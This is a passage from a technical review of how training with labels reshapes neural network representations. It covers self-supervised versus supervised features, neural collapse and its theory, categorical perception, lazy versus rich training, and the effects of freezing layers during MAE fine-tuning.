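Luthra and colleagues also explain why a linear probe can succeed when classes are not compact. For a pair of classes, they measure the spread of a class along the line joining the two centres, and separately its spread in all directions, each divided by the squared distance between the centres. With m labelled examples per class, the probe's error is at most

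(C − 1) × (14 × spread along the line + 28.5/m × total spread),

with both spreads averaged over pairs of classes. The total spread matters when m is small, because a few examples give a poor estimate of where the centres are. With many examples, only the spread along the line matters. The earlier example of two parallel rows of dogs and cats is an extreme case, with a large total spread and none along the line. Luthra and colleagues find that unlabelled training produces representations of this general kind, with little variation along the line between centres and much more elsewhere. Measures of compression would therefore underestimate how much class structure such a network has before it receives any labels.

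### The same architecture with and without labels

Comparing two networks layer by layer can show where labels make a difference. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) uses CKA on 10,000 new images to compare six ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, three with SimCLR and three with labels.

One study compared residual networks trained with and without labels, looking at both the running sum passed from block to block and the part each block adds. The running sums were similar at matching depths through most of the network but diverged quickly in the last group of blocks. The added parts were similar only in the earliest layers, so the two kinds of training reached similar representations by different steps.

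Linear probes became more accurate with depth in both networks, including in the last layers, where their representations diverged. In those layers, the label-trained network moved rapidly towards representing only the class, while the SimCLR network became less sensitive to cropping and recolouring. Learning to ignore these alterations also made the classes more separable in the SimCLR network, but training with labels did not make the label-trained network ignore them.

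Grigg and colleagues flattened each layer into one very long vector, and CKA scores for unrelated layers rise with width. Width alone can't explain the similarity, because what each block adds is just as wide and scored low. Part of the divergence in the last layers may come from differences in training rather than from the labels. SimCLR trained for 1,300 passes through the data with heavy image alterations, while the supervised network trained for 300 with milder ones.

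Networks trained with and without labels look more similar under model stitching. Bansal and colleagues connected the lower layers of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, using SimCLR, SwAV or DINO, to the upper layers of a label-trained network. The accuracy penalty was at most about 5 percentage points at every depth. In a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA between the same two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

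Smith and colleagues showed that a stitch can succeed on any well-separated clusters, even if the networks rely on different cues. This objection is strongest for the last layers. In the first half of a network the classes are still mixed, so a stitch has no clusters to relabel and must pass on features that the upper layers can use.

Bansal and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only two classes, animals and objects, or with some or all of the labels replaced at random. The first half of the layers was as good as in a network trained on the correct ten labels, even when half the labels were random. These layers got worse only when all the labels were random. This suggests that the early half of an image classifier depends mostly on the images, and that the labels need only some relation to them.

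*On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025) compared pairs of networks trained from the same starting weights, on the same batches with the same augmentations. One network used the ordinary contrastive loss and the other used the negatives-only version, which uses labels. In one illustration, the weights had moved in directions 85.7 degrees apart, while the representations of one class were only 27.8 degrees apart. The similarity between the two networks' representations, measured by CKA and RSA, stayed high throughout training and was higher with more classes.

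They also prove a lower limit on this agreement, but the limit weakens as the factor e^(2/temperature) grows, where the temperature is the number that divides the similarities before the loss compares them. This factor is about 55 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 490 million at 0.1. At low temperatures, the evidence for agreement therefore comes from the experiments, on data sets from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, rather than from the proof.

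The negatives-only loss uses labels only to avoid pushing apart examples of the same class, and it never pulls them together. Networks trained with an ordinary classification loss resembled networks trained without labels less than the negatives-only networks did. Much of the labels' effect on the last layers therefore seems to come from pulling examples towards a class centre.

### Training on activity that contains no objects

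Unlabelled training depends on the photographs people choose as well as the crops and colour changes they choose. People collected ImageNet and CIFAR as pictures of particular classes, usually with one object in the middle. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across a mouse's retina before its eyes open, so nobody had chosen any objects in the data. They recorded about 60,000 frames of these waves from four retinas and simulated about 237,000 more.

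They trained a ResNet-18 with the SimCLR objective, treating consecutive frames of a wave as views of the same thing, then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on photographs. Pretraining on waves clearly improved recognition of ten particular photographs shifted to different positions, but only slightly improved classification of CIFAR-10 photographs. With the frames in shuffled order, pretraining gave lower accuracy on the shifted photographs than a random network did. Recorded and simulated waves worked about equally well.

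Ligeralde and colleagues also measured manifold capacity, using 50 manifolds of 20 images each. When each manifold was a set of shifted copies of one photograph, capacity rose across the layers of the pretrained network, and the manifolds became smaller and varied in fewer directions. When each manifold was a CIFAR-100 class, capacity stayed near 0.1 in every layer of every network. That is the lowest possible value for 20 images per manifold, a twentieth of the capacity of 2 for single points. By this measure, the images of a class were no easier to put on the same side of a linear boundary than 20 random images.

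A network trained on retinal waves can learn to partly untangle one object seen in many positions, but not to group different dogs together, which appears to require experience with photographs. The grouping by class in Ben-Shaul and colleagues' networks therefore probably depended on the content of the images as well as the training method. Animals do get visual experience, and exposure to images without reward changes the visual cortex of mice.

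### A boundary that comes from notation

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found extra distance across the boundaries between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100 in six language models, though nobody had trained the models to treat these as category boundaries. Studies of categorical perception usually take such extra distance as a sign of category learning.

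Cacioli placed the numbers from 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences, averaged each number's activations over several sentences and measured the distances between all pairs. One prediction for these distances used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. Another added a fixed amount whenever one number had one digit and the other had two. The second prediction matched the measured distances better in every layer that Cacioli had designated as primary, in all six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbouring numbers. Adding the fixed amount raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 at 100. At 15, where the number of digits does not change, it made the match worse.

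Instruction training did not create the effect, which was equally strong in the base version of Llama 3, trained only to predict text, and in the instruction-trained version. The effect also does not require the ability to sort numbers by how many digits they have, since only two of the models could do this reliably when Cacioli asked them to.

Temperatures, by contrast, showed no extra distance between values that people call cold and values they call hot. Cacioli concludes that a jump in the written form of the input is enough to warp a representation, and that knowing the words for a category was not enough here. Cacioli acknowledges that the temperature test is weak because people disagree about where cold ends and hot begins. The models' training text also contains phrases such as "single-digit", which may have given them some indirect information about the boundary between 9 and 10.

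Any study that attributes warping to labels therefore needs to measure the distances between images before training with labels. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal had that baseline for their series of images that changed from a 4 into a 9. Without it, the peak they found at the boundary could have come from uneven steps between the images.

### Frozen features in recent vision models

The accuracy of a classifier trained on a network's frozen features measures how well the network can already do a classification task before labels change any of its hidden layers. By 2021, such classifiers already had high accuracy with DINO, a method that trains networks without labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, notes that DINO's frozen features did better than label-trained ones at finding similar images, detecting copies and segmenting video.

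Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested many of its successors in the same way in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for two sizes of vision transformer. The attentive probe has a small trainable block that can select which parts of the image to use, while the linear probe gets a fixed summary of the image.

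| Method | Small, linear | Small, attentive | Large, linear | Large, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (fills in hidden pixels) | 49.8% | 66.4% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Bootleg (predicts hidden layers) | 70.4% | 75.3% | 79.1% | 80.6% |
| iBOT (matches several views) | 77.0% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| DINOv2 (matches several views) | 80.6% | 81.5% | 85.4% | 85.9% |

DINOv2 was also trained on a different, larger set of images and learned partly by copying a bigger network, so its method alone does not explain its lead. In Bootleg, Lowe and colleagues' own method, the network predicts several hidden layers of a slowly updated copy of itself.

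*DINOv3* (2025) introduced later models in the same family and compared their frozen features with those of networks trained on images and their captions. Captions name many of the objects in a picture, so they act as weak labels. The DINOv3 release included a linear ImageNet classifier only for the largest model, which has 7 billion weights. *CanViT* (2026) describes new linear probes for the five smaller models, all of which matched or exceeded the best accuracy the DINOv3 team had reported for those models. For models like these, fitting an output layer to the labels is enough to classify most images correctly, without changing the hidden layers.

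By contrast, the small version of MAE, the masked autoencoder, holds much more class information than a linear probe can extract, since the attentive probe scores 16.6 points higher. The gap is even larger on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species, where the large MAE scores 51.8% with a linear probe and 76.3% with an attentive one. Some of the gap arises because the information lies in particular parts of the image, which the fixed summary blurs. Another reason may be that the last layers have to prepare for predicting pixels. Lowe and colleagues cite earlier findings that features in such networks become more abstract up to a middle layer and then less abstract.

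Training with labels therefore has to change MAE's representations much more than DINOv2's, although neither network was pretrained with labels. Researchers have used MAE to measure how much of this change they can achieve by fine-tuning only the last few blocks.

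## Theory of what a label loss does to features

Fine-tuning applies the same loss to DINOv2's features as to MAE's, and the form of that loss explains much of why one network has to change more than another. If h is the last hidden layer's activation vector for an input, the logits are Wh + b, where W has one row of weights per class and b holds the biases. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities p, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to h is Wᵀ(p − y), where y is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss therefore falls fastest when h moves along Wᵀ(y − p).

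### The push on one example

Suppose there are three classes with weight vectors w1, w2 and w3, the network's probabilities are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and class 1 is correct. Then y − p is (0.8, −0.7, −0.1), and the push on h is

0.8w1 − 0.7w2 − 0.1w3.

This moves h towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the others, mainly that of class 2, to which the network wrongly gave the highest probability. Regrouping the terms gives 0.7(w1 − w2) + 0.1(w1 − w3). The boundary between classes 1 and 2 is perpendicular to w1 − w2, so the larger term pushes h directly towards the correct side of that boundary. Its coefficient, 0.7, is the probability of class 2.

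The gradient on the features has no component parallel to all the boundaries, so it can tighten a class only along the directions that the output layer uses. In the earlier example of two long rows of dogs and cats, if the output layer already uses only the vertical direction, the gradient has no horizontal component and does not push to narrow the spread within each row.

The push also shrinks as the error shrinks. If the three weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, the push in the example has length 1.31. Once the probabilities reach (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), its length is 0.03. When a flat boundary already separates a class from the others in the pretrained layer, the errors fade as soon as the output layer learns that boundary, and the features barely move.

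How far they move before then depends on the output layer, because the same errors also train W. Each step moves w1 towards h and the other weight vectors away from it, in proportion to the entries of y − p. A new output layer usually starts with small random weights, so the push on h is weak and its direction is roughly arbitrary, even though the errors are large because every class has a probability of about one third. The push strengthens as W grows.

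In a real network, training changes h only through weights that all inputs share, so the features of two similar photographs tend to move together even if their labels differ. The gradient at h reaches earlier layers through the derivatives of every layer in between, which can stretch, rotate or cancel it.

### Why compression continues after the last mistake

If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 in a two-class task, it classifies the example correctly, but the cross-entropy loss is still 0.67. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of 1, which would take infinitely large logits. Every correctly classified example therefore still produces a gradient on the logits, and the gradient is largest for the examples closest to the boundary.

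Training with cross-entropy loss can shrink the difference in logit lead between two examples of the same class, even when the network already classifies both correctly. Suppose that in a two-class task the correct logit leads by 1 for the first example and by 4 for the second. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.27 for the first and 0.018 for the second, so the first receives a push 15 times as strong. If the output weights stay fixed and each activation vector can move freely, a lead of m grows at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). By the time the first example's lead reaches 6.90, the second's has only reached 6.95, so the gap has shrunk from 3 to about 0.05.

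Harnad and colleagues described this same fading force in their cube of hidden units. It should produce steady compression along the class direction, but Ciceri and colleagues did not find that in their small network. The classes expanded again once the network began to fit the hardest images, probably because a layer of 20 units could not move those images without moving others.

### Neural collapse

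In large classifiers, this process ends in a very regular state. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image data sets and kept training after the training error had nearly reached zero. They found four changes in the last hidden layer and the output layer, which they collectively call neural collapse.

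1. The activation vectors of each class converge on their class centre.
2. The class centres, measured from the average of all centres, become equally long and form equal angles with one another, as wide as possible.
3. The output weights for each class line up with that class's centre.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose centre is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the last two when the output layer is the best linear classifier for the features.

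The angle depends only on the number of classes, K. Subtracting the mean of the class centres from each centre gives vectors that sum to zero. If each vector has length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives c = −1/(K − 1).

| Classes | Cosine between centres | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
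| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° |

With many classes, the class centres are nearly perpendicular, so the centre for dogs is about as far from the centre for wolves as from the centre for lorries. At this point, the layer's features for the training images no longer reflect any similarity between classes learned in pretraining.

Test accuracy rose by a median of only 0.35 percentage points between the point of zero training error and the end of training. On ImageNet it rose from 47.3% to 50.1% in one network and fell in the other two, from 65.4% to 64.5% and from 65.0% to 62.4%. Papyan and colleagues also chose each network's learning rate by its test error at the last epoch, which favours high final accuracy. Resistance to small adversarial changes in the images improved more clearly.

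*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found collapse on the training images but not on the test images, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Similarly, the extra tightness in Ben-Shaul and colleagues' label-trained networks was mostly limited to the training images.

The internal structure of a class can also become less stable as the class tightens into a cluster. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained perceptrons with six hidden layers and computed the correlations between the activations of all pairs of units for each class. They split each class in half and compared the correlations in the two halves. While the spread within classes fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more, the difference between the halves rose to 14 to 242 times its initial value, depending on the data set. One likely reason is that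 correlations ignore scale, so once almost all variation is gone, they describe only the tiny remainder. Many units had also become inactive for some classes but not others. On CIFAR-100, the share inactive for a given class rose from 20% before training to 56% at the end. Removing most of these units reduced the growth in the difference between halves but did not eliminate it.

### What weight decay adds

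Cross-entropy alone does not explain why within-class spread should disappear in directions the output layer ignores. It also does not fix the scale of the weights or features, since doubling W doubles every logit and lowers the loss of every correctly classified example without changing the features. Most training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small proportion at every step and so penalises the large weights that produce large logits. The network can then get large logits with the smallest weights by spreading the class centres as widely as possible and removing differences within each class.

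The usual proof of this uses the unconstrained features model, also called free features, which drops the network and lets the last hidden layer's vector for each training example take any value. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) reviews proofs of this kind, which show that the best solution is fully collapsed for several losses and that gradient descent reaches it in some settings. Because the model leaves out the images, random labels have the same collapsed optimum as correct ones.

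A calculation that keeps the weights shows how unused directions fade. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks without non-linear functions, trained on squared error. They start every weight matrix as a rotation scaled by a small number ε. If there are K classes, all learning happens within 2K directions of each weight matrix. In the remaining directions the strength after t steps is

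ε(1 − learning rate × weight decay)ᵗ.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and the weight decay of 0.0005 that Papyan and colleagues used on most data sets, it halves about every 14,000 steps, or 35 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128. Without weight decay it stays at ε, so whether within-class variation remains depends on the initial size of the weights.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that a form of neural collapse can occur without weight decay in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and very small initial weights. Early in training, each unit turns towards the inputs of one class, and the features of different classes become perpendicular. Later, gradient descent's tendency to widen the margin between classes aligns the features within each class along a single ray. Their lengths still differ, so only their directions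 collapse. The proof requires any two inputs of the same class to be positively correlated and any two of different classes to be negatively correlated. Such classes are linearly separable from the outset, so training with labels tightens a grouping that is already in the data.

### The same factor at every layer

Neural collapse describes the last hidden layer. Earlier experiments had also found a pattern across layers. In those experiments, each layer of a trained classifier multiplied a measure of within-class spread relative to between-class spread by roughly the same factor, so the logarithm of the measure fell roughly linearly with depth. If the factor is one half, ten layers reduce the measure about a thousandfold. Yaras and colleagues set out to explain this pattern as well.

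This curve and the three-phase GDV curve that Schilling and colleagues found may partly show the same thing on different scales, although they seem to contradict each other. For two equally large classes spread over many dimensions, the GDV depends almost entirely on the ratio of within-class to between-class variance.

| Within-to-between ratio | GDV |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.06 |
| 1 | −0.37 |
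| 0.1 | −0.76 |
| 0.01 | −0.93 |

A network that cut the ratio tenfold at each step would produce a flat stretch, then a steep fall, then a plateau. This cannot be the full explanation, because the fall on CIFAR-10 slowed at a GDV of only about −0.1.

In a deep linear network, each layer reduces the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by about the same factor, because training strengthens the directions that carry the class by about the same amount in every layer and leaves most others near their starting strength. If the class directions have strength 1 and the others 0.5, each layer cuts the ratio to about a quarter of its previous value. Yaras and colleagues prove their result for inputs scaled to have equal variance in all directions and apply it to class separation when the inputs are perpendicular to one another.

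The proof can explain only so much because its inputs are perpendicular, and so already linearly separable under any labelling. Wei and colleagues' theorem shows that a linear layer cannot change separability unless it loses dimensions. Each layer can therefore make equal progress without making the classes any more linearly separable.

*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka et al.) studies the separate role of non-linear steps by building a network from two kinds of operation. The first applies relu to a fixed set of wavelet filters, which respond to edges and textures at different scales. This moves class centres apart without any learning. The second projects the result onto learned directions and shrinks every value towards zero, which reduces variation within classes while keeping the centres in place. The combined network matched the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10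 and ImageNet. Training mainly reduced the variation within classes, although the filters already had a good deal of knowledge about images built into them.

### Depth divided by width

*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) predicts the strength of the compression from the architecture and the data, which the earlier proofs do not. The paper considers a network with L hidden layers of N units each, whose weights have a bell-shaped distribution around zero before training, and calculates the most probable similarities between training examples in each layer after training on the labels. Each layer multiplies the within-to-between ratio by the same factor, about 1 − r/N, where r depends on the data and the network. Together, the L layers multiply it by about e^(−rL/N).

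At large width, r itself depends on depth and width only through L/N, and so does the total compression. Its formula is

exp[−W₀(μτe^(Kτ))],

where τ = L/N, W₀ is the Lambert function (the number w for which weʷ equals the given value), and μ is the number of examples per class divided by the strength of the class directions in the input, adjusted for the scale of the initial weights. With five classes and μ = 40, a network of 16 layers and 256 units keeps 33% of the original ratio. Doubling the depth to 32 layers leaves 18%. Doubling the width as well brings it back to 33%.

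In Gawade and colleagues' numerical solutions for five bell-shaped classes, widths from 64 to 512 gave almost the same curve when plotted against L/N. Networks trained with a noisy form of gradient descent followed the predicted factor after a slower start in the first few layers. The exact law holds only for linear layers and inputs in which all classes are equally similar to one another. With a smooth non-linear function and a four-class version of XOR, the theory still correctly predicted the direction, but the trained networks collapsed more in the deeper layers than predicted.

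The formula also implies that a very wide network of fixed depth hardly compresses its classes. *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2023) finds the same for non-linear networks, including convolutional ones. The similarities between inputs in each layer adapt to the data at finite width but not at infinite width. So the amount of change depends partly on the architecture, and two networks can learn the same labels while changing their representations by very different amounts.

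### When collapse is the best solution

Súkeník and colleagues extend some of the theory from free features to real networks. They prove that in residual networks and transformers with layer normalisation (which rescales each activation vector to a fixed size), every solution with the lowest possible regularised loss is close to collapse, and that these solutions get closer to collapse as the network gets deeper. The proof requires only mild conditions on the data, mainly that identical inputs have the same label.

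The argument relies on deep residual networks being able to move points using small weights. Suppose a one-dimensional network has to multiply its input by e², about 7.4, and each block multiplies its input by 1 + x, where x is the block's weight. One block needs x = 6.4, which gives a squared weight of 41. Ten blocks need x = 0.22 each, so their squared weights sum to 0.49, and with a hundred blocks the sum falls to 0.04. With enough depth, the network can move every training example anywhere with almost no weight decay penalty, so its last-layer features are in effect unconstrained.

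The result describes the optimum, and its proof constructs a network that moves the training examples one at a time, which a trained network is unlikely to do. In this form it covers only blocks with one weight matrix. With two matrices per block, as in most practical transformers, the weight-decay penalty does not vanish with depth, and the proof works only if weight decay on those blocks weakens as the network deepens. Under constant weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues give a data set on which the optimum never reaches collapse. In their experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, ordinary training produced stronger collapse in deeper networks.

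Súkeník and colleagues report that, in earlier work on free features followed by several plain layers without shortcuts, the best solution was not collapsed when there were more than two classes. A plausible reason is that weight decay penalizes each plain layer for every direction it passes on, and collapse needs K − 1 directions. When there are many layers, a solution that uses fewer directions has a lower total penalty. A residual block passes on every direction without this penalty.

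Trained networks can also end up using fewer directions. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) made the logits small at the start of training, for instance by dividing them by a large constant (the temperature) before the softmax. The network then had to enlarge its logits to make progress, and the quickest way was to amplify a few directions through all its layers at once. They counted the directions with appreciable variance in the logits.

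| Data set and network | Directions under collapse | Standard training | Small initial logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 99 | 99 | 59 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, ResNet-50 | 99 | 99 | 27 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 | 999 | 947 | 128 |

Two directions are provably enough, in principle, for any number of classes, because if the class centres lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. But with 100 classes spaced evenly around the circle, neighbouring centres have a cosine of 0.998, and the activations would have to be about 500 times as large as in the collapsed arrangement to give the correct class the same lead over its nearest competitor.

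The low-rank networks kept similar accuracy on their own task but transferred badly. For the 100-class ResNet-50, a probe for unfamiliar images lost 50% of its best accuracy by the last layer, compared with 5% under standard training. The same labels can leave a layer with 99 or 27 class directions, depending on a constant in the loss.

### Information and stretched space

The results so far treat classes as clusters. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal ask what the label loss does along a continuous path between two classes, and their 2025 paper starts from an identity. Averaged over all possible inputs, the cross-entropy loss equals

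H(Y) − I(Y; R) + decoding error.

The average cross-entropy loss equals H(Y) − I(Y; R) plus the decoding error. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the input, I(Y; R) is the information about the class in the hidden layer's activity R, and the decoding error is the extra loss from reading R imperfectly. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The decoding error can't be negative, so if the average loss is 0.30, the layer must carry at least 2.00 nats of information about the class.

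To find out what a layer with much information looks like, they add a little random noise to its activity and assume that the inputs vary along a few underlying features x, far fewer than the layer has units. In one dimension the information is approximately

I(Y; R) = I(Y; X) − ½ × average of F_cat(x)/F_code(x).

F_cat and F_code are both Fisher information, a measure of sensitivity. F_cat measures how fast the class probabilities change as x changes, so it is large near a boundary and close to zero well inside a class. F_code measures how well the noisy layer can distinguish x from nearby inputs. To lose little information, a layer should be most sensitive where the class is changing, so it should stretch the space near boundaries.

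As an invented example, suppose F_cat is 9 for the fifth of inputs nearest a boundary and 1 for the rest, and the layer's F_code can average at most 10. Spreading F_code evenly loses 0.130 units of information, while the best division, with 21.4 near the boundary and 7.1 elsewhere, loses 0.098. If F_code can average 1,000, the losses are 0.0013 and 0.00098, so warping saves only about 0.0003 units.

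Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also found that the stretching need not peak exactly at the boundary. For two classes, F_cat is the product of the two class probabilities times the squared slope of the log odds. The product of the probabilities is highest at the boundary, but the slope can keep rising beyond it. When both classes have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, the slope is constant and the peak lies on the boundary. When the widths differ, the peak moves towards the wider class. In one of their settings, the centres are at −1 and 1 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.9, which puts the boundary at about −0.09 and the peak at about 0.005, where the wider class has a probability of 60%. The shift is a twentieth of the distance between the centres, so an experiment on categorical perception would probably miss it.

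They tested the theory on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST with noise in the second layer. After training, they measured F_code along a series of 31 images that change from a 4 into a 9. It was greatest in the transition between the digits, where individual units' responses were steepest. It was also nearly proportional to the cosine distance between neighbouring images, which supports their earlier use of cosine distance as a substitute for F_code.

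### Requirement or by-product

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal call categorical perception a "necessary outcome" of efficient coding for identifying categories. Harnad and colleagues consider this warping of representations a by-product of how training moves them from one arrangement to another.

If warping is a by-product of the move, it should depend on the starting arrangement and should not occur where nothing has to move. The simulations by Tijsseling and Harnad and by Thériault and colleagues both fit this prediction. But the peak between 4 and 9 appears in networks trained without an unlabelled stage, so a poor arrangement left by earlier training cannot be its only cause.

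If efficient coding requires warping, the amount it requires should shrink as the layer becomes more precise. It should also shrink as ambiguous inputs become rare, because the loss of information is averaged over the inputs that occur. The theory assumes that classes overlap, but photographs of dogs and cats hardly do, and the training set doesn't contain morphed images halfway between them. The theory also assumes limited precision. Without noise, a layer that keeps distinct inputs distinct preserves all the information about the class whether or not it is warped, and lazy networks fit their labels almost without warping. Calling warping "necessary" is therefore too strong, because the requirement disappears in wide, nearly noiseless layers.

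The identity also omits much of what happens in a deep classifier. The theory attributes any gain in linear separability to decoding and assumes an ideal decoder, but a real output layer can draw only flat boundaries. Much of the change that labels cause in the middle layers adapts the features to that limited decoder.

Efficient coding seems to better explain where the space stretches, while the mechanics of training seem to better explain how much. If the classes are already separable, correct classification requires neither stretching nor collapse. Both still lower the cross-entropy loss after the network classifies every training example correctly, but the gradient shrinks as the predicted probabilities approach the labels.

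### What changes with a pretrained start

Most of these results leave out the situation of a network that has already learned from unlabelled data.

| Result | Starting point or simplification |
|---|---|
| Proofs of collapse from free features | No network and no inputs |
| Papyan and colleagues | Networks trained on labels from scratch |
| Yaras and colleagues | Linear layers that start as equally scaled rotations |
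| Min and colleagues | One hidden layer with very small initial weights |
| Gawade and colleagues | Linear layers with random weights centred on zero |
| Súkeník and colleagues | Lowest possible loss, whatever the start |
| Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal | Best possible coding, whatever the start |

The last two rows formally apply to a pretrained network, because an optimum does not depend on where training began. But fine-tuning is usually short and uses a small learning rate, so it may stop far from any optimum. For example, weight decay shrinks a direction that receives no gradient by only about 0.2% in each layer over ten passes through 50,000 images, with batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Information that pretraining stored there, such as the dog's pose or the background colour, would remain almost unchanged.

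The formula for the push on h holds for any network at any moment, including the first step of fine-tuning, whatever the inputs and earlier weights. It predicts that pretrained features will move along the directions the output layer uses, and will move most for the examples that layer gets wrong, for as long as the errors last. It does not predict how much the features must move for the network to learn the labels, because the output layer is also learning and may correct the errors first.

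## Experiments that limit how much a network may change

Researchers can measure how much a network must change to learn the labels by restricting the change and checking accuracy. If the network still classifies well when most of it cannot change, learning the labels did not require the changes that the restriction prevented. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a restricted network may also be harder to train.

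### The output scale as a dial

In 2019 Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed that α, a number that multiplies a network's output, can determine how much the network's hidden layers change during training. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights alter the output a lot, so the network can fit the labels while its hidden layers barely change.

A simple example is a network with one hidden activation h and one output weight u, both starting at 1. Its output is α(uh − 1), which starts at zero. Gradient descent changes u and h by equal amounts because they enter the formula in the same way. If the correct output is 2, training ends when uh = 1 + 2/α.

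| Output scale α | uh after training | Activation h after training | Change in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 4.58 | +358% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.73 | +73% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.10 | +10% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.01 | +1% |

The output is correct in every row. Training with a large α is lazy, and training with a small α is rich.

In a real network, lazy training combines millions of weight changes so small that the output depends on them almost linearly. Training therefore resembles fitting a linear classifier to a fixed set of features, which are the slopes of the output with respect to every weight at the start of training. These features draw on all the layers, while a probe on the last hidden layer uses only that layer. The output layer still has to separate the training classes with a flat boundary, but the margin can be tiny because the large α magnifies it. Classes can thus become linearly separable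 through movements that would barely affect CKA or a distance score.

Chou and colleagues varied the inverse of this scale, so that higher settings mean richer training. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and measured manifold capacity in the last layer on test images. Test accuracy improved during training even at lazy settings, but richer settings gave higher accuracy and higher capacity. So a network can learn the labels with little change to its features, but it classifies new images less accurately than one whose features change more.

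They also trained two-layer networks on artificial clusters, where capacity distinguished the dial settings better than accuracy, the size of the weight changes or the CKA between activations and labels did. When they varied how well the clusters suited the task before training, CKA with the labels ranked the starting representations in the wrong order. To support using capacity, they prove that in two-layer networks with fixed random output weights, capacity rises with the size of the first gradient step and accuracy rises with capacity. The proof covers only that step.

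Changing the richness setting also affected how the two-layer networks raised their capacity. From lazy to moderately rich settings, both the radius and the dimension of the class manifolds shrank. At still richer settings, the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. Capacity can still rise in this case. For example, if the radius increases from 1 to 1.5 while the dimension falls from 20 to 10, the approximate formula gives a rise in capacity from 0.10 to 0.14. Measuring only how tightly the classes cluster would miss this improvement.

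In VGG-11, accuracy levelled off early in training, and much of the change in the geometry of the class manifolds came after that. The geometry went through at least four roughly distinct stages. The manifolds first shrank, then became more aligned with one another, then lost that alignment as they moved apart, and finally settled as their centres became slightly less aligned.

How much a network changes also depends on its initial weights. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on decision tasks from neuroscience. They varied the rank of the initial weights, which is the number of independent directions the weights can pass on. All the networks ended with about the same capacity, but the low-rank ones started with less and so changed more. Researchers who had looked only at weight changes had concluded that low-rank networks learn more richly.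 They do, but they also need a larger change, much like the networks of Thériault and colleagues when few features identified the class.

Chou and colleagues found that too rich a setting damaged transfer. They fitted probes for the classes of CIFAR-100 to the networks trained on CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy rose until the richness dial reached about 0.1 and fell sharply near 1.0, although accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on a version with corrupted images, kept improving. In VGG-11 the manifolds of the new classes grew in radius, and their centres became more aligned with the variation inside other classes. In ResNet-18 the manifolds grew in dimension instead. Richer training on one set of labels can therefore raise probe accuracy on new classes up to a point and then lower it, and accuracy on the original task does not reveal the decline.

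None of these networks was pretrained, so the dial experiments measure how much labels change a network that has to learn everything from those labels. Researchers can study the same question in a pretrained network by freezing layers.

### Unfreezing one block at a time

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced MAE, a method that hides 75% of each ImageNet photograph and trains a large vision transformer with 24 blocks to reconstruct the missing pixels. They discarded the separate decoder that did the final reconstruction, then trained with labels while keeping all but the last few blocks frozen.

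| Parts that labels may change | Weights free to change | Accuracy on ImageNet | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only (linear probe) | about 1 million | 73.5% | 0% |
| Also half of the last block | about 9 million | 79.1% | 49% |
| Also the rest of the last block | about 14 million | 81.0% | 66% |
| The whole network | about 300 million | 84.9% | 100% |

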